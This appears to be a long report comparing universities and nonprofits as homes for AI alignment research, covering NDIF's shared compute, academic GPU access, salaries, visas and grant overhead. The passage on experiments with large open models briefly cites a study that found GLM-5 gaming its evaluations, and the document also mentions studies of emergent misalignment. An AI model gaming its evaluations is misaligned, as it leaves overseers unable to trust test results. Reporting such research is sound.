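Many people can share one copy of a model on NDIF because each user's changes apply only to that user's run. On an ordinary cluster, each researcher loads a separate copy, which takes longer for larger models. NDIF keeps some models loaded, though sending data back and forth adds a roughly constant delay. In the developers' own tests, NDIF was faster than a cluster for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

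NDIF has no access to closed models such as Claude. Its developers argue that a company could run similar software on its own machines, letting outsiders study a model without getting a copy. Companies have some reason to hesitate, since detailed activations could help a rival imitate the model. *AI Action Plan RFI*, which Bau and several co-authors submitted to the US government, recommended a federal working group on interpretability standards.

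### The public grant and the machines

The NSF announced a $9 million grant for NDIF in 2024, which runs until the end of April 2028. The agency pays it in instalments and had committed $6.2 million by August 2025, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. The full grant averages $2.25 million a year, less than FAR AI spent on its own research in 2024.

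The grant probably pays mostly for software staff and training, because the chips belong to Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois that the NSF also funds. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight H200 chips and six machines with four older A40 chips each, 32 chips in all. Delta has eight H200 machines and 100 A40 machines, according to NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network*, so NDIF uses a small part of it.

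NDIF offers models too large for most labs to run, but it cannot keep all of them running at once. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and needs about 810 gigabytes of memory at the usual two bytes per parameter. DeepSeek R1 needs at least another 670 gigabytes. The H200 machine cannot hold both because it has only about 1,100 gigabytes. This may be why NDIF's site marks these two models "warm" and two smaller ones "hot".

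Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also thank Open Philanthropy for supporting Bau and five of his co-authors, so the best-known public project in this area has received private money from the same donor as most of the nonprofits.

### Users and results

NDIF's founders wanted academics to study better models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on a general-knowledge test, where guessing scores 25%. Much better open models were available, and the developers suspected that engineering difficulties kept researchers from using them.

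By June 2026, NDIF's site credited the service and its library with more than 110 published papers. A separate page on research NDIF has supported lists only 32. The difference suggests that most researchers ran the free library on their own machines, which would mean the software has been more influential than the shared chips.

The results so far are mostly basic science. *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract, mentions findings on how models encode concepts across languages, process sentences and reason about people's beliefs. Alignment researchers use the same methods, as in the study that ranked attention heads in misaligned models, but the service has no alignment result as well known as Truthful AI's.

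The service's main weakness in late 2026 is the age of its standard models. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, and many alignment researchers want to study something newer. In September 2025, NDIF (2025) invited users to a pilot that would load other models on request. If this works at scale, the age of the standard models will matter less, though users will still share 32 chips.

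Researchers with a US affiliation or a US collaborator can use NDIF's computing power, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. The terms do not mention a university post, so staff at American nonprofits can apparently use it too. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart, proposed because Europe's supercomputing centres were not set up for this kind of interactive work.

### What academics can use

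A 2024 survey found that a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors (GPUs) at a time, and that 85% had no budget for cloud computing, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). The survey had only about 50 respondents, from 35 institutions, so the percentage is rough. It is also two years old, and newer chips and public programmes may have changed researchers' access to computing power.

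Most academics use a campus cluster, which usually costs the lab little or nothing but makes people wait. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, monitored a university cluster of 319 GPUs for ten days in autumn 2024. The median wait was nearly two hours for jobs that needed one GPU and two days for jobs that needed several. A researcher who runs five multi-GPU jobs, each depending on the result of the one before, could therefore spend ten days waiting.

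The cluster had enough GPUs, but on average its users used only 29% of their computing capacity, because each job reserved whole GPUs even if it barely used them. About 80% of jobs also had badly wrong time estimates, which made it hard for the scheduling software to fill the gaps. Better scheduling could shorten the queues without new hardware, but computer scientists cannot change the rules of a shared cluster on their own. Chemistry reserved 38% of the GPU time, and computer science about 5%.

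Academics can also apply to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), an NSF-led programme that offers free computing time. It has supported more than 600 research teams since 2024, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, and NDIF uses it too. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* announced a gift of one million hours on H100 chips, a type that AI companies also use. Split evenly among 600 teams, that would give each team one chip for about ten weeks. The NSF has offered up to $35 million over five years to an organisation that would run the programme.

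NAIRR is meant to spread access, but earlier public machines have tended to benefit better-resourced universities most. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities were about 71% of users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Nonprofits can also apply to NAIRR, according to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025).

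The National Research Platform also offers free GPU time and ready-to-use open models to member universities, including UW–Madison. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, opened its computing cluster to academic safety researchers in 2023.

AI companies also give researchers free credits or subscriptions. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten public access programmes, six of them run by leading AI companies. Nine of the ten stated who could apply, but six of the ten did not state how long access would last. Without knowing that, a PhD student would struggle to plan a dissertation that depends on the credits.

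### The same order in two settings

A nonprofit has no campus cluster, so it pays for most of its computing, usually in one of three ways. It can rent chips from a cloud company by the hour, which suits short experiments. It can reserve a cluster for months at a lower hourly price, but it pays even when the machines are idle. It can also buy access to a closed model and pay by the amount of text it sends and receives.

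A team that wants eight high-end chips for a month needs 8 × 24 × 30 = 5,760 chip-hours, which would cost about $17,000 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. The typical steps are as follows.

| Step | University lab | Research nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The professor and a grants officer check that the grant allows cloud services | The project lead checks the budget and any conditions set by donors |
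| Supplier | The purchasing office asks for competing quotes, or a written reason to skip them | The team chooses a supplier |
| Contract | Legal and security staff review the terms | The director or operations manager signs |
| Payment | The university pays the invoice and usually adds overhead | The nonprofit pays by card or invoice |

A university that already has a contract with a large cloud company can skip much of this, and a professor there may get the chips within a day or two. The delays come when the supplier is new to the university, as cheap GPU companies often are. A nonprofit's process is shorter because the same few people know the project, control the money and sign the contract. A nonprofit under a fiscal sponsor loses part of this advantage because the sponsor has to sign.

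University approval processes can delay the use of even free AI products. Lavinda won a free 25-seat subscription to an AI model for a scientific team at a US university. The university required staff to consult the IT department before acquiring any AI product, so Lavinda asked for approval to use it with students on public data. The request received a ticket, but 18 days later nobody had given a substantive reply. One unanswered request does not show how common such delays are, and the university may have been reviewing it internally. But a nonprofit of ten people would probably have decided in one conversation.

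Moving quickly also has risks. A nonprofit that reserves a cluster for a year based on a one-year grant may be unable to pay the bill, and it may have no one assigned to check the contract. Large nonprofits such as Resolution can afford such commitments more easily.

### Which experiments need what

Alignment researchers need chips, access to closed models and engineers in very different proportions, depending on the experiment.

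| Experiment | Main limit | Better placed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting closed models | Access | Either for public models, nonprofits for unreleased ones |
| Fine-tuning small models | Researchers' and engineers' time | Either |
| Studying large open models | Engineers, then chips | Universities for models that NDIF hosts, well-funded nonprofits for the newest |
| Training from scratch | Chips | Either for small models, companies for the largest |

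Researchers don't need their own chips to prompt a closed model, and anyone can pay to use the public version. Early versions and records of how the company trained the model are not for sale. Access to them depends on an agreement with the company, which a nonprofit can usually accept more easily than a university. Cost can also limit researchers who test AI agents on thousands of long tasks, and free credits help with that.

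Fine-tuning small models is practical on a campus. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a single research GPU, and the wait for one GPU is short enough that a group can run several experiments a week. The Hebrew University study of emergent misalignment covered 12 open models, so a university group can do this work at considerable scale. Truthful AI's main training run on a closed model probably cost less than $100 through OpenAI's paid service. A capable student can manage a few dozen runs, though an engineer can speed up a project that needs hundreds.

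Large open models are harder to study, though one machine is enough for some of them. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model using one machine with four 48-gigabyte GPUs. Four is also the typical number of GPUs in the 2024 survey, so a lab with good enough cards could study a model of that size without NDIF. Larger models soon require several machines. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite a 530-billion-parameter model that needs a terabyte of GPU memory just to run, and a researcher with enough chips must still write code to keep track of the pieces of the model.

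NDIF in effect lends its users the engineers who have solved this problem, so it helps universities more than a gift of chips alone would. But its users are limited to the models it can load, while a nonprofit with its own engineers can start on a new model as soon as it comes out. Better software is reducing this advantage. *vllm lens*, a newer tool, can spread a very large model across many machines, though its makers say it is less flexible than NNsight without extra work. They point to a 2026 study that found GLM-5, an open model with about 750 billion parameters, gaming its evaluations, which researchers could hardly have learned from a small model.

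Training a model from scratch depends mainly on access to chips. A lab with NAIRR time or a nonprofit with a good grant can train small research models, which are useful because the researchers control everything the models learn. This allows the kind of controlled comparison that Transluce could not make with o3.

Neither university departments nor alignment nonprofits are equipped to train the largest models. Voltage Park's entire gift to NAIRR, one million chip-hours, would run 100,000 chips for ten hours. In 2024 companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models that the research group Epoch AI counted, and universities produced none. FAR AI's Adam Gleave told Transformer that "computer science in academia is not structured to support" training on this scale.

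### Access inside the companies

David Krueger, who has moved from Cambridge to the University of Montréal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to use the strongest models. Transformer also reports that access varies within companies, and that some employees say they have little more than academics do. It gives no numbers, but the claim is plausible, since companies restrict their own staff's access to their best models and need most of their chips for products. A researcher choosing between a university and a company therefore has reason to ask what a particular team can use.

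Krueger had considered the problem in about 2021, when he took his position at Cambridge. A commenter on his post *AI x-risk reduction* worried that academics in fields that depend on large models might do little important research themselves and mainly train students for industry. Krueger suggested working with companies or pressing for "big government $$$", and was fairly optimistic about what researchers could learn from small, simplified problems. NDIF has government funding, though $9 million is not a large amount.

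## Pay and hiring

Alignment groups need people who can use their chips, and universities and nonprofits pay those people very differently. Their pay is fairly easy to compare in California. The University of California publishes its salary scales, and its central administration, the UC Office of the President, says they are the same on every campus. State law requires most employers to include a salary range in job adverts, and nonprofits disclose their highest salaries on Form 990.

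### Current pay

PhD students in computer science at Berkeley usually work for the university as half-time researchers. From October 2026 they earn $3,174 to $4,480 a month, depending on their step in the UC Office of the President's *Graduate Student Researcher Fiscal Year Salary Scale*. Over twelve months that comes to $38,088 to $53,760. Most students continue paid research through the summer, according to the department's graduate handbook.

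The university also covers tuition and health insurance. The University of California's *ASE Compensation Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the example of an Irvine student from outside California on the top pay step in 2025–26. The student gets $52,212 in wages and $38,507 in tuition, fees and insurance, excluding benefits for dependants. The student can't spend the second sum, but the lab or the university has to fund it.

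Postdocs across the University of California earn at least $71,491 in their first year and $85,736 in their sixth, according to UCSF's *Pay and Benefits*. Professors may pay more because the scale has no maximum. In January 2026, UC Berkeley advertised a job for an experienced engineer at $111,000 to $116,000 (*Research Software Engineer / Data Scientist*).

Assistant professors of engineering earn $111,400 to $139,200 for nine months under the UC Office of the President's salary scale, *Faculty--Ladder Ranks--Business/Economics/Engineering*. A professor whose grants cover all three summer months earns a third more, or about $148,500 to $185,600.

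The best public evidence on company pay comes from visa filings, in which employers state the salaries of foreign staff. Business Insider reviewed filings from early 2025 and found average base pay of about $290,000 for technical staff at OpenAI and about $390,000 at Anthropic. The filings covered only a few dozen people and did not include equity.

| Post | Employer | Annual pay | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
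| PhD student, half-time | University of California | $38,088–$53,760 | October 2026 |
| Postdoc, minimum | University of California | $71,491–$85,736 | October 2026 |
| Research software engineer | UC Berkeley | $111,000–$116,000 | January 2026 |
| Assistant professor, nine months | University of California | $111,400–$139,200 | October 2026 |
| Research engineer | FAR AI | $100,000–$190,000 | Undated advert |
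| Research scientist | Truthful AI | $150,000–$275,000 or more | Undated advert |
| Research scientist or engineer | Transluce | $250,000–$500,000 | 2026 |
| Technical staff, base pay | OpenAI | About $290,000 on average | 2025 |

The FAR AI figures come from its *Research Engineer* advert, and the Transluce figures come from its *Research Scientist/Research Engineer* advert. Transluce offers the same range to researchers on mental health and child safety, who don't need to be machine learning engineers. One of its engineering posts starts at $310,000.

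A new PhD who takes a first-year postdoc at the minimum salary earns at least $28,500 a year less than an engineer at FAR AI, and at least $178,500 less than one at Transluce. The university also provides a traditional pension for its career staff and faculty. FAR AI matches retirement savings only up to 2% of salary, according to a newer *Research Engineer* advert.

### FAR AI's rate in 2022

FAR AI, then called the Fund for Alignment Research, offered its first research engineers $50 to $100 an hour in July 2022, or $100,000 to $200,000 over a working year of 2,000 hours. Its later range of $100,000 to $190,000 does not appear to be an increase.

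Employment terms have improved more than pay. FAR AI's 2022 recruits were contractors, so they paid for their own health insurance, took holidays unpaid and covered both the employee's and the employer's share of payroll tax. FAR AI could not employ them directly because its fiscal sponsor did not allow it, according to FAR AI's *Operations Manager* advert. Full-time staff in the US now get 25 days of paid leave, and FAR AI pays 94% of their insurance premiums.

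It has also added better-paid senior posts. A Senior Research Engineer can earn $150,000 to $250,000 and a Research Lead $170,000 to $270,000. The $270,000 maximum is just above the bottom of Transluce's pay scale.

### What the tax returns show

FAR AI's 2024 tax return, as copied on Siviq, lists a research scientist who received $135,623 and a research engineer who received $135,342. Both sums are in the lower half of the ranges FAR AI has advertised for those jobs. Only six of its 22 employees received more than $100,000, the bottom of the advertised range for an engineer. Some of the others probably joined partway through the year or did different work, so the count is only weak evidence that FAR AI pays less than it advertises.

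Gleave, the chief executive, received $229,331 in 2024. LucidoData's *FAR AI Inc* lists $143,628 for 2023, the year Gleave finished a PhD.

Other nonprofits paid more. The Center for AI Safety paid a research engineer about $192,000 in 2024 and its executive director $321,000, according to LucidoData's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. Redwood Research paid its chief scientist $323,000, and it paid $146,000 to a member of its technical staff who is listed on the return only until July (LucidoData's *Redwood Research Group Inc*). If that was seven months' salary, the annual rate was about $250,000. So some alignment nonprofits were probably paying researchers salaries at the bottom of Transluce's current range two years ago.

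Transluce's salary range is harder to check. According to Siviq, the top officer's pay in its tax return, filed under the legal name Clarity AI Research Inc, is higher than at 73% of similar nonprofits, but that is weak evidence of what its engineers earn. The salaries it pays in 2026 will not appear in a return until 2027.

### What sets each figure

University personnel departments assign each staff job to a grade with a minimum and maximum salary. A manager who wants to offer more has to consider "internal equity", meaning what colleagues with similar jobs and experience already earn. The January advert for a research software engineer was for a centre that builds software for wildlife sound recordings, but an alignment lab at Berkeley would hire its engineers under the same system. A large raise for one engineer would give the others a reason to complain.

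The grades allow higher pay than departments budget for. UC Berkeley's *Associate Development Engineer*, an advert for an engineer in the computer science department's teaching labs, listed a budget of up to $126,400 in a grade that went up to $163,900. Berkeley also commits in its adverts to staying within the posted range and warns that offers near the top are unusual.

Union contracts set the pay scales for students and postdocs. Even postdocs who earn more than the minimum must get a raise of at least 3.5% in October 2026. Professors have the most room to negotiate, and engineers, whom alignment labs find hardest to recruit, have the least. In *Assistant Professor* (2025), an advert for up to seven posts in electrical engineering and computer sciences, UC Berkeley promised pay above the scale "to meet competitive conditions". A campus can add a recruitment allowance of up to $92,500,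 or $201,400 in exceptional cases, according to the UC Office of the President's *2026-27 Academic Salary Program* (2026).

Nonprofits have no pay grades, but federal law limits them to "reasonable compensation". Tax regulations define this as what similar organisations would ordinarily pay for similar work in similar circumstances. A chief executive who receives more owes a tax of 25% on the excess, and 200% if they do not pay the excess back. Board members who knowingly approved the payment can owe tax too. If board members without a personal interest set the salary after collecting figures on comparable pay, and record their reasons, the Internal Revenue Service has to show that the salary was unreasonable. FAR AI's board, two of whose three members are independent, compares the chief executive's pay with that of managers at nonprofits of similar size, field and location.

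These rules probably limit salaries less than one might expect. The penalties target people with substantial influence over the charity, which an ordinary engineer does not have. The regulations also allow comparisons with for-profit companies, so a nonprofit that competes with OpenAI for staff can cite OpenAI's salaries. Charity law also cannot explain why FAR AI pays its engineers less than Transluce.

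The difference in pay has more to do with what donors will accept. In its fundraising appeal, Transluce budgeted $6.6 million for its existing research. That would cover 17 salaries of $375,000, the middle of its range, with nothing left for chips, or 45 salaries of $145,000, the middle of FAR AI's range for engineers. Donors to Transluce are betting that a smaller group of highly paid people will achieve more, and Coefficient Giving made a similar bet when it agreed to fund Resolution's unusually high salaries.

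Nonprofits have no shares to give, which makes it hard for them to match AI companies' pay. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Apollo Research can now offer shares because it has become a company, but their value depends on products it has only begun to sell.

### Getting an offer

FAR AI's *Research Scientist* advert lists four hiring steps: a 72-minute programming test, two interviews with technical staff, and then a paid work trial of up to a week. An earlier version also had a screening call and a longer trial, of one to two weeks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, uses a similar mix of coding tests and interviews, with an in-person trial of about two days. A candidate who is free to start could probably finish either process within a month.

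A trial lets the employer see how someone works, which a CV doesn't show. But trials are awkward for people who already have jobs, and a foreign candidate's visa may not allow paid work for a second employer. METR pays for trials only where visa rules permit, and FAR AI offers to look for other tests for candidates who can't do one.

Some small groups save time by hiring people they know. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a new research team, told Transformer that it was "so much easier" to consider an acquaintance than a stranger from the internet. Hiring this way favours people who already live near the field's offices and go to its events.

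A university professor can choose a postdoc without a departmental search, and the slow part is the paperwork. A faculty search takes most of a year. Berkeley opened its search for computer science professors on 9 October 2025, closed it on 1 December and planned for the new hires to start on 1 July 2026. Applicants sent statements on research and teaching, summaries of three publications and three to five letters of reference.

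They also needed a doctorate or a place on a doctoral programme. A postdoc needs a completed doctorate. Engineers do not need one, and for its software post Berkeley required a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. But staff engineers usually cannot apply for grants in their own name or supervise PhD students, so they work on other people's projects. FAR AI accepts several years of research experience in place of a PhD and invites people with unconventional backgrounds to apply. OpenAI's *Research Scientist* advert mentions first-author papers or projects as evidence of a track record.

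### Losing a job

Most nonprofit employees in California work "at will", so either side can end the job at any time for any lawful reason. FAR AI's contractor posts in 2022 could end on 30 days' notice. At the University of California, most career staff below management level have a probation period, after which a manager needs a documented reason to dismiss them. The university can still lay them off when a grant ends.

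PhD students have low pay but relatively secure funding. Berkeley's computer science department promises doctoral students funding for the whole degree if they make good progress, and it has some money for students whose advisers run short. Researchers at a nonprofit have no such fallback if it loses its main grant.

Tenure gives professors the strongest job protection, but it takes years to earn. The University of California gives assistant professors at most eight years to win promotion, and those who fail must leave. A tenured professor can lose the post only for serious misconduct or incompetence, after a hearing before other faculty, or, rarely, because the university closes a programme. Oxford's hiring freeze on the Future of Humanity Institute showed that tenure does not guarantee the right to hire.

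### Visas

Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign, and the usual work visa for them is the H-1B, for jobs that need a specialist degree. The government issues 85,000 new H-1Bs a year under a cap, including 20,000 for people with advanced US degrees. Far more people want one, so employers enter candidates in a lottery in March, and the winners can start in October. Since early 2026 the lottery has given better odds to jobs that pay well for their occupation and region, which helps companies.

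Universities, their affiliated nonprofits and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the annual cap on H-1B visas, so they can apply at any time of year and skip the lottery. Until January 2025, a nonprofit had to be mainly engaged in research to qualify as a research organisation. Now research need only be one of its fundamental activities. The change matters for organisations such as FAR AI, which spends only about a third of its budget on its own research. A project under a fiscal sponsor may not qualify, because the sponsor is the legal employer and may do little research itself. A nonprofit that becomes a for-profit company loses the exemption.

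The exemption also ties people to exempt employers. A researcher who got an H-1B through Berkeley and wants to join OpenAI generally has to enter the lottery first, unless an earlier visa already counted against the cap.

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. Universities have to pay it even though they are exempt from the H-1B cap. The fee is more than a first-year postdoc's annual salary and equals 40% of the salary at the bottom of Transluce's range. The government later clarified that the fee does not apply to people already in the US who change from a student visa to an H-1B without leaving, which exempts most foreign students who graduate from American universities. A federal judge upheld the fee in December 2025. It was due to expire in September 2026 unless the president extended it, so an employer making an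 offer abroad should first check whether it still applies.

Universities can often avoid the problem for postdocs by using the J-1 exchange visa, which has no annual cap. However, some J-1 holders must return home for two years before they can get an H-1B.

An exempt employer may still choose not to sponsor visas. The California Policy Lab at Berkeley advertised a data analyst job at $95,000 to $130,000 and told applicants that it was not a visa opportunity (*Senior Data Analyst*, 2026). FAR AI and Transluce both offer to sponsor visas. A foreign engineer might therefore find it easier to join a nonprofit than a campus lab, even though the university's legal position is clearer.

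### Departures to companies

The most careful count of AI professors leaving for companies covers 2004 to 2018. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found about 220 such departures from US and Canadian universities. Roughly 150 of these professors left outright, and the rest kept a part-time university post. Departures rose over the period, reaching about 40 in 2018. Gofman and Jin also found that students at the universities that lost professors later founded fewer AI start-ups.

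The count stops before the boom in language models, and the salaries offered have grown a great deal since. It also leaves out the much larger group of people who never became professors. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020.

Across AI as a whole, companies have clearly drawn far more people from universities than nonprofits have. According to the 2025 headcount of AI safety groups, nonprofits have a little over 200 technical staff, about the number of professors alone that companies had hired by 2018.

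Within alignment the answer is less certain. By the same headcount, fewer people do technical safety work at companies than at nonprofits, so nonprofits may have taken as many alignment researchers from universities as companies have. But the headcount does not record where people worked before, and some nonprofit staff came from companies or straight from short training programmes. Of CHAI's four graduates in 2023, one went to a nonprofit and one to a company, but that is a tiny sample.

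Nonprofits may also lose people to companies later. An engineer who learns to run large experiments at FAR AI becomes more attractive to OpenAI, and FAR AI would struggle to match an offer from OpenAI.

### Why people stay

Professors can earn more than university pay scales suggest. They can consult within the university's limit on outside work, or run a nonprofit alongside their post, as Steinhardt does. This lets them keep tenure and still earn part of a market salary. PhD students and postdocs have fewer such chances, and foreign students risk their visas if they work more than half-time during term.

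Choice of topic is probably a stronger attraction for people with unusual ideas. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, legal and communications staff who reviewed papers before publication, mostly for how they would look. Researchers learned to avoid projects they did not expect to be approved. Nonprofits allow more freedom, but a junior researcher there generally works on the director's agenda, which has to interest a donor. A tenured professor can spend ten years on a question that no funder likes, if it needs little money.

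Professors also get students, and someone who enjoys teaching may stay at a university for that reason alone. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard who was about to become a professor at Boston University, told Transformer that AI safety was a "super, super hot topic" and that universities were not short of applicants. A team of PhD students is also cheap. Five on the Irvine package would cost about $454,000 a year before overhead, less than Transluce's top salary for a single researcher.

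## Overhead: how much of a grant reaches the research

The $454,000 a year for five PhD students at Irvine covers only direct costs, the money a grant spends on the project itself. Universities add overhead, also called indirect costs, to pay for buildings, electricity, libraries, IT, and the offices that run payroll, order equipment and submit proposals. They charge it as a percentage because metering things like heating for each experiment would be impractical.

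The overhead rate is normally a percentage of direct costs, not of the whole grant. A university with a 50% rate collects 50 cents on each dollar of direct costs, so overhead takes a third of the total. APLU, an association of public universities, says overhead typically makes up 25–33% of a federal research grant, which is equivalent to 33–49% of direct costs. Many universities have official rates well above this because those rates do not apply to every direct cost.

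### How a university gets its federal rate

A US university negotiates its overhead rates with one federal department, usually Health and Human Services, and other agencies generally have to accept them. The university adds up what it spent on buildings and administration in a recent year and works out how much of that supported research, partly by measuring floor space. It then divides that amount by the direct costs of its research. If $60 million of the building and administrative spending supported research and the direct costs were $100 million, the university would propose a rate of 60%. Government negotiators check the figures and often settle on less, and the agreed rate lasts for several years.

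Federal rules limit the administrative part of a university's overhead rate to 26 percentage points. Yale agreed to a 67% rate in 2024 (Ayele, 2026, *Yale Challenges NSF's Indirect Cost Cap*), so at least 41 points of it must be for buildings, libraries and similar costs. Universities usually have a lower rate for projects they run in rented space off campus, often just the 26% for administration.

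The rate applies to a base called "modified total direct costs". The Department of Energy (2024) lists what the base includes, and the University of Minnesota's *Modified Total Direct Cost Base & Exclusions* lists what it leaves out. The main items for an AI lab are as follows.

| Purchase | Does federal overhead apply? |
|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | Yes |
| Cloud computing and paid access to models | Usually, as services |
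| A server costing $10,000 or more | No |
| A cheaper computer | Yes, as supplies |
| PhD students' tuition | No |
| Money passed to a partner institution | Only on the first $50,000 |

The thresholds for equipment and partner institutions were half as high until 2024, according to Northern Arizona University's *Specific updates to Uniform Guidance*.

The exclusions make sense in general, since a $300,000 machine doesn't create 60 times as much paperwork as a $5,000 one. But a lab that buys a server pays no overhead on it, while a lab that rents an identical server from a cloud company pays the full rate on every invoice. Some universities waive overhead on cloud services to remove this difference. Each campus decides for itself, so a professor has to ask the local grants office before writing the budget.

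### A $1 million grant

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of alignment work outside the companies, sets its own limits on overhead. Under its *Policy on Indirect Costs*, a university may charge at most 10% of total direct costs, including tuition and equipment, and nothing on money it passes to a partner. Coefficient Giving calls the university limit non-negotiable and typically holds other organisations to 15%.

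If a $1 million grant has to cover both direct and indirect costs, the direct part is $1 million divided by one plus the overhead rate. At 10%, that is $1,000,000 ÷ 1.10 = $909,091. The table compares this with a nonprofit's share and with a federal grant at an illustrative rate of 60%.

| Terms | Direct costs | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, university, 10% | $909,091 | $90,909 |
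| Coefficient Giving, nonprofit, 15% | $869,565 | $130,435 |
| Federal, 60%, on all costs | $625,000 | $375,000 |
| Federal, 60%, with $400,000 of owned machines | $775,000 | $225,000 |

In the last row, the lab spends $400,000 on machines, which carry no overhead. Dividing the remaining $600,000 by 1.6 leaves $375,000 for everything else. If the lab spent the $400,000 on cloud computing without a waiver, it would have only $225,000 left for people. Buying the machines leaves two-thirds more money for salaries, but the lab then has to keep using chips that age quickly.

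On a $1 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the field's main funder, a university may take about $39,500 less in overhead than a nonprofit. This weakens one common argument for leaving a university. When GovAI considered becoming a nonprofit, one attraction was much lower administrative overhead. An American group that relies on Coefficient Giving would save little or nothing on its overhead rate by leaving, though it might still save a great deal of time.

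The funder's overhead rate affects the case for a charity like BERI, whose engineers cost a campus lab no overhead. The saving is large compared with a federal grant at 60%, but small compared with a Coefficient Giving grant at 10%, where BERI's speed matters more than the saving.

### Why the percentages mislead

A nonprofit can record as direct costs many things that a university has to pay for out of overhead. The federal rule, as reproduced by the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, sets no universal test for separating direct from indirect costs, but a grantee must treat the same cost the same way each time. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) lists office upkeep, executives' salaries and accounting as typical indirect costs for nonprofits. Coefficient Giving's looser definition counts as indirect only general expenses that the grantee does not allocate to a specific project. A nonprofit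 with one research programme can allocate its researchers' office rent to that programme, and perhaps the office manager's salary too.

FAR AI's accounts show how much the classification of costs can matter. In 2024 its administration cost about 14.5% of its other spending, just within a 15% limit. But the accounts list its shared Berkeley office, which cost slightly more than administration, as a separate programme. That is reasonable, since other organisations use the office, but a university would pay for a similar building largely through overhead. Transluce's planned 5% may depend on similar choices.

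A university can also charge tuition to a grant, which a nonprofit doesn't have. On a Coefficient Giving grant, the Irvine student would cost $90,719 plus 10% overhead, or $99,791. The student would receive $52,212 of this in wages, and most of the rest would go to the university as tuition, fees and overhead. Tuition pays for the student's doctoral training, but a donor who looks only at the 10% will overestimate how much goes to research.

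The third distortion makes universities look cheaper than they are. A campus with a 60% rate would normally collect $545,455 in overhead on $909,091 of salaries and cloud services. Coefficient Giving would pay $90,909, leaving the university about $455,000 short by its own accounting. The university can't recover the difference by raising its federal rate, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires it to count research for non-federal sponsors when it calculates that rate. It has to cover the shortfall from tuition fees, the endowment or other income.

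Hosting an alignment group probably actually costs well under $455,000. The negotiated rate is an average over the whole campus, including biology and chemistry labs with expensive ventilation, while alignment researchers mostly need desks. But their servers need power and cooling, and the lab pays no federal overhead when it buys them.

A university that loses money on a grant has some reason to resist it. Many universities will accept a reduced rate only if the funder has a written limit for all universities, as Coefficient Giving does. A department may still prefer professors who bring in federal grants, especially if it gets a share of the overhead. Low overhead can also slow hiring, since overhead pays the staff who process it. If a 10% limit applied to FHI's £13.3 million grant, Oxford would have received at most £1.2 million of it for overhead. That could still have paid for several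 administrators, but only if the money reached the philosophy faculty.

### Researcher-years per grant

A donor can avoid some of these problems by asking how many years of a researcher's work a grant would buy. The table below assumes that the whole grant is spent on people, and that benefits and payroll taxes add 25% to each salary. The student's package already includes insurance, and the calculation assumes that everything in it except wages is exempt from federal overhead. The federal column uses the 60% rate for universities. For nonprofits it uses 15%, which MIT's *De Minimis Rate for Subawards* gives as the most that an organisation without a negotiated rate can normally charge.

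| Researcher | Annual pay | Years from $1 million, Coefficient Giving | Years from $1 million, federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD student, Irvine, top step | $52,212 | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| First-year postdoc, University of California | $71,491 | 10.2 | 7.0 |
| Research software engineer, UC Berkeley | $113,500 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Research engineer, FAR AI (2024) | $135,342 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Researcher or engineer, Transluce | $375,000 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

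The Berkeley and Transluce salaries are the midpoints of the advertised ranges. The FAR AI salary is what one engineer received, and pay there may have risen since.

On a Coefficient Giving grant, salaries affect costs much more than overhead does. A postdoc costs about half as much as a FAR AI engineer, while the gap between the 10% and 15% overhead limits changes the cost by less than 5%. Overhead matters more on a federal grant. The Berkeley engineer costs less than FAR AI's under Coefficient Giving's terms but more under federal terms.

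The nonprofit figures are too high if the organisation records rent and operations staff as direct costs. If these took a fifth of the direct money, the grant would buy about 4.1 years of a FAR AI engineer. The student figure also overstates what the grant buys, because new PhD students take courses and are still learning to do research, so a year of their time is worth less to a project than a year of an experienced engineer's. Whether that difference justifies Transluce's salaries can't be judged from a count of years.

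### The federal dispute

In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, announced that it would pay at most 15% for overhead. The Department of Energy, the NSF and the Department of Defense announced similar caps by June. At a university with a 60% rate, a 15% cap would have cut the overhead on each dollar of eligible costs by three-quarters. APLU, two other associations and groups of universities sued all four agencies, and 22 state attorneys general separately sued the NIH.

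Federal district courts in Massachusetts blocked all four caps, so negotiated rates did not change in 2025. On 5 January 2026 the First Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the ruling against the NIH's cap. According to the law firm Venable's summary, *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful*, the court found that the cap violated a clause that Congress had put in every annual health spending law since 2018 and conflicted with the health department's own regulations.

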